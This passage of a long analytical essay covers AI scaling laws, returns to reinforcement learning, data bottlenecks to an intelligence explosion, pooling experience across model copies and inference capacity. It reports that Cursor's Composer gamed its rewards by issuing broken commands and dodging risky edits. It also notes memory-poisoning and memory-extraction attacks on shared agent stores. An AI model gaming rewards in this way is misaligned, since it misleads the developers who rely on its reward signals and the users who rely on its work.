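Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the published constants were wrong and the formula fitted the data badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected constants give about 20, which is the ratio they had used to train Chinchilla itself. The main lessons of the original work still held after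 this and other checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that they hold under three ways of counting the models' weights.

With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, has a loss of about 1.974, of which 1.817 is the floor. Ten times the computing, divided well between weights and data, lowers the loss to 1.921. A hundred times lowers it to 1.886, and a thousand times to 1.863. The improvements are 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023, so each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about a third less than the one before.

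### Whether larger models could learn from as little as people do

People seem to learn from much less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour has taken in some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

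One possible explanation is size, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and a leading model at perhaps 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, models might reach human sample efficiency just by getting larger. The calculation below checks this using the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

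1. The cost of training is proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, the lowest loss comes where *a* times the size penalty equals *b* times the data penalty. The size penalty is then 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data penalty.
2. The loss above the floor is therefore 1.82 times the data penalty.
3. Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow 1.82 times before the loss is back where it started.
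4. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28. It grows 1.82 times when D shrinks by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

Unlimited weights would thus cut the data needed by a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to about 10. Twenty times as many weights, enough to match his figure for the brain, would cut it by a factor of about 4.5. Even with an infinitely large model, a developer who now uses 20 trillion tokens would still need 2.4 trillion, nearly 12,000 times what a person gets.

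In general, the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). The corrected constants and a later refit of the Chinchilla data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) both give a smaller saving.

| Source of the constants | a | b | Data saved by unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
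| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 times |

Constants of this kind may be unreliable. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the alternative fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing needed to reach a given loss. Patel's conclusion is less sensitive to this uncertainty, because the saving can never exceed e^(1/a), whatever the value of *b*. With *a* at 0.34, the limit is about 19. For unlimited weights to save a factor of 1,000, *a* would have to be below 0.145, less than half the lowest estimate in the table.

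The calculation assumes that the developer began with the best division between weights and data. Many developers instead train smaller models for longer, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B had about 214 tokens per weight, and at that ratio the corrected formula gives a saving of a factor of about 33. On the other hand, the formula may underestimate the loss of huge models trained on little data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar amounts of computing. An infinitely large model would have far fewer tokens per weight than even those runs. Neither correction comes close to a factor of thousands.

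A more basic problem is that next-token loss is an odd way to measure people, who are much worse than language models at predicting text. Readers made this point in the comments on Patel's essay, and one added that a small fall in loss might bring a large rise in skill, perhaps in the ability to learn from examples in the context window. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it gives the amount of data a larger model needs to reach the same loss, and learning a trade may take a different amount.

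### How large the human advantage is

Patel considers the objection that evolution did most of people's training for them, and that a lifetime of experience is only the last stage. He replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for pre-trained weights. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good internal signals about what to learn, and that the learning itself takes place within a lifetime. This is a good answer to the idea that people inherit knowledge, but AI developers still have to find such settings and signals.

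Another objection is that people take in far more than words. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sensory input is counted, but higher figures are defensible. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds or so that a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to about 250 terabytes, compared with around 80 terabytes for the text of a 40-trillion-token training set. But people born blind are just as intelligent, as Patel points out, and deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in fewer words than his figure of 200 million. Most of this sensory data therefore cannot be what makes people intelligent, though it may help them learn what particular words refer to.

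Some of the starkest comparisons between human and machine learning are unfair because they set an experienced person against an untrained network. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but already knows what a road is and that a child may follow a ball into it. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by redrawing a simple platform game so that its ladders, monsters and keys were unrecognizable. People had finished the original in under two minutes. With the main visual cues hidden, they needed more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. A broadly trained language model also learns quickly in the right conditions, and can often pick up an invented notation from one example in its context window.

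Yet this doesn't explain why models need so much training after pre-training, when they are no longer blank. Patel observes that an educated person can learn another programming language without being taught by a hundred professors, whereas developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have. A person might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. No one has built a general learner that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

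Algorithms can narrow the gap in restricted settings. EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, learns a model of how a game behaves and uses it to plan and to practise on imagined continuations. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was above the human benchmark, though people still did better on 11 of them. The system learns more from each real experience by doing more computation on it, which is the exchange Greenblatt expected.

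Greenblatt also argued that developers can tolerate inefficient learning because they train a model once and deploy it many times. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks but doubts that it holds for jobs that produce unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now supplies much of the improvement that pre-training used to. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from OpenAI's charts for o1, the company's first reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in the computing used for each answer raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised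 it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, was roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

Ord then compared this with pre-training, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computing as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that getting the same gain by using more computing per answer would take about 1,000 times as much, or three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, it would take a millionfold increase to match the gain from one GPT generation.

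The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it. He expected this cheap growth to end after perhaps one more jump.

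The estimate rests on a few charts from one company, with the numbers missing from an axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's distinction between better training and longer thinking but calls the data thin. It adds that the slope depends on the training method, and that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. The high cost of longer thinking may also be temporary. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, another reached that score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

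A much larger set of experiments supports the point about method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning, mainly with a model of 8 billion weights and mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

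R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the computing used and M the computing needed for half the possible gain. B sets the steepness. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M, after which more computing adds almost nothing. The researchers could fit the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and forecast the rest.

Computing the last layer of the network at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Other changes to the method only made the model reach the ceiling sooner, and some methods that looked best in short runs were worse in long ones. So if one method levels off, a developer can't conclude that reinforcement learning in general has levelled off.

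Each of these curves also describes one model practising on a fixed collection of problems. The main experiments used about 53,000 problems, many of which the model practised repeatedly. Returns to practising the same problems must diminish, because the model can at most solve all of them, but developers can add new kinds of problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves accurately forecast mathematics scores at up to twice the compute, but were less accurate for coding and planning.

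Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks. The best score rose from 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The last increase works out at about 16 points a year, slightly above the average of 14 that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024.

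This counts against a general stall, but it is weaker evidence about returns, because the index measures what models can do regardless of the inputs used, and developers increased those inputs throughout. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. One would expect steady progress from rapidly growing inputs either if returns were diminishing and companies were spending more to compensate, or if methods had improved as Epoch AI suggested. The difference matters for a takeoff because a company cannot keep multiplying its spending by ten, whereas better methods might help produce further improvements in methods.

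### The Goodhart Singularity

Data might run short even if computing power and methods do not. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce a system better than people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues in five steps that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would do very well on its own tests but disappoint everywhere else.

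1. Skill comes from practice. Reed sees little sign that models gain one general ability that carries over to everything. They outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and lose at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI developers, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to repair one failure in a leading model.

2. AI companies lack the material to practise most things. Their training text contains a great deal of writing about work but few records of people doing it. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. A model trained on strategy articles learns to write convincing advice, which is different from learning to win.

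3. Sample efficiency cannot make up for this. A learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some, and for many tasks there is none in usable form. Reed suggests imagining how well models would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he believes that most occupations are in that position now.

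4. Simulation cannot make up for it either. An AI that has not mastered a task may be unable to tell whether its simulated practice is helping. On SWE-bench, a programming test, Reed reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He adds a more speculative point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want comes to light only when they choose, so the data do not exist anywhere until somebody offers them a product.

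5. The data for most skills will therefore come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The argument depends most on its third step, which is open to an obvious objection. New employees also start with no experience of the job, and they are useful within months. An AI that learned as quickly could be deployed without knowing the job and learn it at work. Reed answers that researchers could not perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on, like the one evolution had.

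### Forethought's reply

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* in September 2026. The paper considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving software on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. It argues that during such an explosion, AI researchers would develop a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. AI systems would then need only as much data about each job as a human trainee does.

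The reply depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either. Engineers designed the transformer, the architecture behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory. AI companies could also select for this kind of transfer by developing algorithms on coding and mathematics, testing whether they can learn World of Warcraft, accounting software or an old government computer system, and keeping those that transfer best.

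This is a persuasive answer to the claim that a data centre offers nothing varied enough to test a learner on. The examples are weaker evidence about sample efficiency. AlphaZero could play as many games as it liked with perfect knowledge of the rules, and transformers needed huge amounts of data in each new field. Of these, only humans learn from little data and transfer what they learn widely, and nobody knows how to reproduce that. Forethought itself is unsure whether training from scratch will reach human sample efficiency. It puts more hope in better learning within the context window. It expects this to require "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal representations instead of words, and plausibly a change in architecture as large as the introduction of the transformer.

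Forethought also identifies two ways a shortage of data would slow the explosion. Developers now improve their data by drawing on what people already know, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build example financial models. Once AI has surpassed the best people, it will have reached what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling and will have to construct better examples than any that exist. It could do this by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both take more work than copying an expert.

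The other drawback is a "paradigm tax". Models can work with current AI techniques because they were trained on millions of explanations and programs that use them. When AI invents a new technique, no such examples will exist. A model that needs many examples might therefore discover a better method but use it less well than the old one. To benefit fully, it would have to write its own examples or learn to manage without them.

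Forethought expects both to slow progress without preventing acceleration, and the notes to its newsletter edition give an example. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still much faster than the first.

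The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the shortage slows each step by the same factor. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the second six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought assumes a constant factor because neither step can use the human stock of examples. That is plausible for the loss of human help, but less clear for checking the results, which could become harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement about a process nobody has observed.

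Forethought concedes that limited data already reduces the gains from pre-training and might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and with it the start of the explosion. Reed told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that mastering the research process itself requires data. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly objected that AI may need something like human sample efficiency before it can speed up its own progress, because good judgement about which experiments to try has to keep up with a changing field. Forethought thinks AI could match human researchers without that efficiency, through greater numbers, speed and knowledge, with people handling the parts where data is scarce. Whether progress would then accelerate also depends on the returns to research and the computing power available for experiments.

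Reed and Forethought both expect that after an intelligence explosion, AI would still need data from real work to learn the world's jobs. Reed thinks collecting that data will be slow and laborious. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year.

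That guess depends on firms agreeing to share their data, which many regard as their main advantage over competitors. Forethought illustrates how a deal that would benefit everyone could fail. Three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third could demand $4 of it because nobody could make a sandwich without its product. The two that sold would be left with $1 between them, down from $2, so each firm has a reason to hold out. Forethought expects private arrangements to solve most of this, with an AI learning from one firm's data and working only for that firm. It accepts that learning would then be slower than if firms combined their data.

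Even if everyone consented, recording 1,000 people for four months would not capture a complete five-month project. Old files would supply some longer examples if they recorded why people made their decisions.

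## What copies gain by pooling their experience

If each firm's AI learned only from that firm's data, as in the private arrangements Forethought expects, 10,000 bookkeeping instances at 10,000 firms would each learn separately. If the developer then pooled their experience, the amount retained would depend on whether it combined their notes, recorded sessions or weights.

### A common store of notes

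Instances can pool experience without training if they all write to one store and search it. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) built such a store from successful runs by about 35 language models. They cut each run into pieces of up to five steps and filed each piece under the situation that came before it: the task, the last few actions and what the agent could see. An agent in a similar situation could then look up the steps that came next in a successful run.

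Average success rose from 47% to 55% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. It reached 64% when a small program, trained to predict which pieces would help, chose among the search results. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, success rose only from 18% to 20%, about two more tasks out of 88. Success on ALFWorld rose steadily as the store grew, but on WebArena it dipped with half the store and recovered with all of it, perhaps because half the store contained plausible matches but too few good ones.

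A store can also grow too large. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared shared stores that a model kept editing with stores that only grew. On three sets of coding tasks, the edited stores ended up with 40, 17 and 1 entries, while the stores that only grew had more than 460 each. The edited stores gave better scores on all three sets. Since a single entry was enough to do this on one set, these tasks may also have had few lessons worth passing on.

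Bad notes do more harm when agents share them. When Hu and colleagues replaced expert demonstrations on a web-browsing test with the agents' own imperfect runs, success fell by 5.9 percentage points with sharing and by 1.5 without it. This was partly because shared notes usually concerned the website the agent was using, so errors in them did more damage. A malicious contributor could plant a harmful note for every later reader to find, and Kim and colleagues' store has no defence against that. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also raises the possibility that goals and values, as well as skills, could spread between instances through a shared memory.

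### One model trained on everyone's sessions

A developer can instead collect the sessions and use them to update a single model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its programming agent, Composer. The company gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights by reinforcement learning, then tests and releases the result. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, code edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains, reported by Cursor itself, are modest for so much data. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy, so the model needs large batches to make progress.

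Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor discarded sessions containing an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. In a pooled model, such a habit reaches every user with the next release.

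Users' reactions can mislead a model even if it isn't exploiting them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small Qwen models work by day for a simulated user and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one test, the user could see the conversation but not whether the model had completed the task. A separate program read the user's reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the user had thanked the model. In a shopping test, models that trained on a larger share of failures tended to perform worse by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.81 over 97 two-week runs.

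Each of these models had its own user, so the experiment did not involve pooling. Pooling would help with some of the errors it found, because users' random mistakes average out over a million sessions. It would not help with errors caused by politeness, because if most customers thank the agent for a certain kind of failure, a larger sample only makes the model more confident that those failures were successes.

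Other researchers have tried to get more than a reward out of each session. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as the extra material for self-distillation. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts written lessons from runs on the user's side, trains them into the weights on a central server and sends the improved model back out to collect more.

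### Averaging separately trained weights

Averaging doesn't require anyone to hand over sessions. In federated averaging, which Google researchers proposed in 2016 for training on phones, a server sends the same weights to every device. Each device trains its copy on local data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them and starts another round. Model merging usually does this once, with models that developers have already trained for different purposes. If θ₀ is the shared starting point and vᵢ is the change that training made to copy *i*, the simplest merged model is

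θ = θ₀ + (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/k.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested how the result depends on *k*. They trained specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and programming, and evaluated 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The average loss closely followed

L = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where L∞ is the floor for a model of that size and *b* is a small correction. With *b* at zero, merging five specialists closes 80% of the distance between one specialist's loss and the floor, and merging nine closes 89%. The explanation is mostly statistical. Each specialist's change contains a part that all of them share and a part peculiar to itself. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and reduces the variance of the rest in proportion to 1/k, and near the starting point the extra loss is proportional to that variance.

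This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to merge a million copies. Suppose one copy in a million learns to handle an unusual customs form, which requires raising a certain weight by 1, and none of the others changes that weight. Averaging the copies raises it by only a millionth. Averaging therefore keeps what the copies learned in common but nearly erases what only one of them learned, although rare lessons are the main reason to deploy so many. A developer could count unusual changes more heavily, but that would also amplify the mistakes and malicious changes that averaging dilutes.

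### Millidge's hive mind

In a conversation with Patel, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested distilling the copies into a shared model (Patel, 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). Agents that learn continually would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind model", which would absorb it in batches. Each agent could be a specialist, with a general core of reasoning ability and the knowledge its job requires.

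Developers already use a version of this internally. They train several specialists from one starting model, then distill them into a single student. The calculation is nearly the same as in self-distillation, except that the teacher for each task is the specialist in that field rather than the student itself given extra material.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining six specialist models at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The specialists had trained long enough to move well away from their starting point.

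| Method | Share of the specialists' average gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain averaging of weights | 24.1% |
| Basic distillation from all six | 30.0% |
| Best method of merging weights | 42.3% |
| Best earlier method of distillation | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0% |

Basic distillation damaged an existing skill, lowering the student's score on business tasks with tools from 72.9 to 69.3. The paper's method starts from the averaged weights, so the student and its teachers are already likely to produce similar words. It trains the student on problems that a specialist solves and the student doesn't, gives each specialist equal influence, and uses a frozen copy of the averaged model to limit how far the student drifts. A short final stage then trains whichever skills still lag. It raised the general reasoning score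 from 76.8 to 78.9 but lowered the scores for two other skills by almost a point each.

The 97% is a share of a small gain, from the starting model's 70.1 to the specialists' average of 73.7. Still, the table shows that methods range from losing most of what specialists have learned to keeping nearly all of it. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) traces some of the loss to feedback on following instructions, which varied several times more than feedback on mathematics and so dominated the student's updates. The student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Rescaling the feedback reduced the problem.

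Millidge's proposal would need the same thing on a far larger scale. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each, which the developers loaded one at a time because they did not all fit on the processors together. Distilling a million teachers this way would be infeasible, but a developer could first train one bookkeeping model on the sessions of the copies that did bookkeeping, and then distil a few hundred such occupational models into a general one. In *Continual Policy Distillation from Distributed Reinforcement Learning Teachers* (2026), a student model keeps learning from new teachers as tasks arrive and can add components to accommodate them. However, all of these teachers learned from scored tasks, whereas agents returning from ordinary jobs would have learned from a mixture of useful feedback and mere politeness.

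### What the millionth instance adds

Even with perfect pooling, a developer might not need a million instances. Patel argued in December 2025 that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less. He doubted the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that the returns might follow a power law, in which case each tenfold increase in instances would cut errors by the same proportion.

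One commenter replied that many jobs have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a large part of the work. He thought that in research, even the billionth copy would notice important things the others had missed.

If, for example, errors fall as n^−0.3, where *n* is the number of instances, ten times as many instances would halve the errors, and going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would cut them about eightfold. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, that eightfold cut would raise the share of 100-step jobs it finishes from 37% to 88%. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion instances, would add only about ten percentage points.

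Suppose a situation arises once in 10,000 jobs. A person who did one job each working day would meet it about once in a 40-year career. A thousand instances each doing one job a day would meet it about every ten days, and a million would meet it about a hundred times a day. If one good example is enough to learn from, a thousand instances would learn to handle it within weeks, and the other 999,000 would add little. The extra instances help with situations that arise once in ten million jobs, which a thousand instances would meet about every 27 years and a million about every ten days. Such situations are a tiny part of the work, so the extra instances are valuable mainly where one mistake can do great harm, as in medicine or banking, or where one discovery is worth a great deal, as in research.

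Patel's power law and his reader's long tail are compatible, and one can produce the other. Suppose the *i*-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^s, and the shared model handles a situation correctly once any instance has encountered it.

1. After N jobs, the instances have probably met every situation with a frequency above about 1/N. These are roughly the N^(1/s) most common ones.
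2. The remaining situations, which the model still gets wrong, make up a share of the work proportional to N^−(1−1/s).
3. An exponent of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an *s* of about 1.43.

If a job had a shorter tail, with each situation half as common as the one before, errors would fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, and a thousand instances would soon have learned nearly everything. The main disagreement is about how long the tails are in particular jobs and what the rare cases are worth, and nobody has measured either for a deployed system on this scale.

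The experiments with shared notes give some support to both sides. Hu and colleagues divided the same web-browsing experience among 20 simulated users in different ways. Other users' notes raised an agent's success rate by 4.1 percentage points when it had no experience of the website it was tested on, by 1.3 points when it had experience of the site for half its tasks, and not at all when it had such experience for almost all of them. This fits Patel's view that further copies of familiar experience add little. However, variety was worth much more than volume in Kim and colleagues' household test, where 31 of the 34 contributing models supplied only 1.4% of the store but almost a third of what agents retrieved.

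A million identical copies may provide less variety than would be expected from their number. If they all share a blind spot, they can encounter a rare case a hundred times a day and misread it every time.

More copies save calendar time, whatever the exponent. A million instances gather as much experience in a day as a thousand do in nearly three years. So learning can still be fast despite diminishing returns, if the results of each job become clear quickly.

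### What firms cannot or may not share

Some experience is useless outside the firm where an instance acquired it. Patel describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training an image classifier for this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thinks that building a separate training process for every detail like this would cost more than it saved. Pooling experience doesn't remove the problem, because lessons from one laboratory's slides may be wrong for another's. Copies could still share what they learn about how to adapt quickly to a new laboratory.

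Other experience does harm when it is shared. One employee's coding procedure may be useful to everyone, but her preferred way of naming variables is not, so Hu and colleagues' system shares procedures and keeps each user's preferences private. When a version of the system also showed agents other people's preferences, the agents sometimes followed them, even though the system had labelled whose they were and told the agents not to.

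Firms also have knowledge that would be useful elsewhere but that they can't or don't want to share. Law firms and hospitals owe confidentiality to their clients and patients, and few companies want their pricing methods to reach a competitor through a shared model. Removing names and details helps only up to a point. *XferAgent* (2026) strips task-specific information from the experience its agents share, but offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, describes an attack that extracts users' stored interactions from an agent's memory using only well-chosen questions. Federated averaging keeps the raw data where it was collected, but researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the model updates.

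In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects AI companies to press customers to share anyway. They might charge less to firms that allow training on their sessions, or refuse their best models to firms that don't. On the illustrative power law, if only a tenth of customers took part, the shared model would make only about twice as many errors as it would if they all did. That estimate holds only if the tenth is a representative sample. If every bank refused, for example, the model would have no banking sessions to learn from.

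A firm that refuses to pool its experience could keep private weights, but it would need to be large, because a processor runs a model efficiently only when it produces many outputs at once from the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs to produce more than 2,400 outputs at a time, and that an individual with private weights might use over 100 times as much computing for each output. Small firms would have to make do with private notes or a small set of extra weights added to the common model.

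### Whether the leading developer pulls away

In the same August essay, Patel predicted that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model would attract the most users and the hardest work, learn the most from them, and get further ahead. Eight months earlier, by contrast, he had expected competitors to keep up. He thought continual learning would arrive gradually, as in-context learning did, with human-level performance perhaps another five to ten years away. One laboratory would make some initial progress, and its rivals would work out how by using the product, then soon match that progress and slightly improve on it. He also pointed out that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition.

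The December argument holds better for methods than for experience. A rival can copy a training technique after seeing it work, or hire someone who knows it, but it can't copy a billion private sessions. Whether those sessions produce a runaway lead depends on how strongly customers respond to quality.

Suppose a leader has ten times as many users as its rival, errors fall as n^−0.3 with the number of users n, and each new model learns only from recent sessions. The leader's model then makes half as many errors as its rival's. If halving the errors attracts four times as many customers, the leader's advantage in users shrinks from tenfold to fourfold in the next round and to about 2.3-fold in the one after. The advantage grows only if halving the errors attracts more than ten times as many customers. Customers would have to be very sensitive to quality for that to happen, though they might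 be if only the better model is reliable enough to work without supervision.

Cursor's experience suggests that usage data can help a smaller company catch up. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the company's own programming benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%, both at their highest settings. Cursor has relied on open weights from another company, Moonshot, so it came close to the leading models without training one from scratch. But even with a great deal of data from its own users, it did not beat those models on its own benchmark.

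Patel's August essay gives another reason to expect lasting advantages. An AI that has spent months learning a firm's habits is hard to replace, because the firm would have to train a new one from the beginning, so the AI's developer could charge more for it. This would protect the profits of every developer that already has customers, including those that are behind. It would also make early release more important. By Patel's account, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a competitor's weaker model could have spent those four months learning from customers, who would then have a reason to stay.

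## How many copies the hardware can run

A developer can gather experience from a million jobs only if it has the processors to run a million instances. Estimates of how many it could run usually start with the cluster that trained the model, because any cluster that can train a large model can also run a great many copies of it.

### The usual estimate

Let N be the number of weights that the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens.

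1. To generate a token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in all.
2. Training on a token takes about 6N operations. Processing the token takes 2N, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. The whole training run therefore takes 6ND.
3. If the cluster finishes in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T operations a second.
4. Dividing by 2N gives the number of tokens it could generate each second, which is 3D/T.

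The number of copies a cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. A cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could generate about 10.4 million tokens a second, enough to run about 208,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each.

*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* makes a similar calculation and concludes that larger training runs leave room for more copies. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a run with 100 times as much compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. If that run also lasts 100 days, its cluster can run ten times as many copies of the larger model. If human-level AI came from a small training run, the training cluster would support fewer copies, but the developer could try to rent more chips.

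*Counting AGIs* collects earlier estimates. One is 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running at 10 words a second each, equivalent to about 80,000 at 50 tokens a second. Amodei expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it.

### Why chips generate more slowly than they train

These estimates assume that chips do as much useful arithmetic when generating text as when training. Chips can process all the tokens of a text at once in training, but they have to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, and they fetch the weights from memory again for every token. Fetching the weights takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for one user, so developers use each fetch to generate text for many users at once, which is called batching.

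Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot that has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to go through the weights once, whether it is serving one user or hundreds. Suppose each of B users submits 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack needs about

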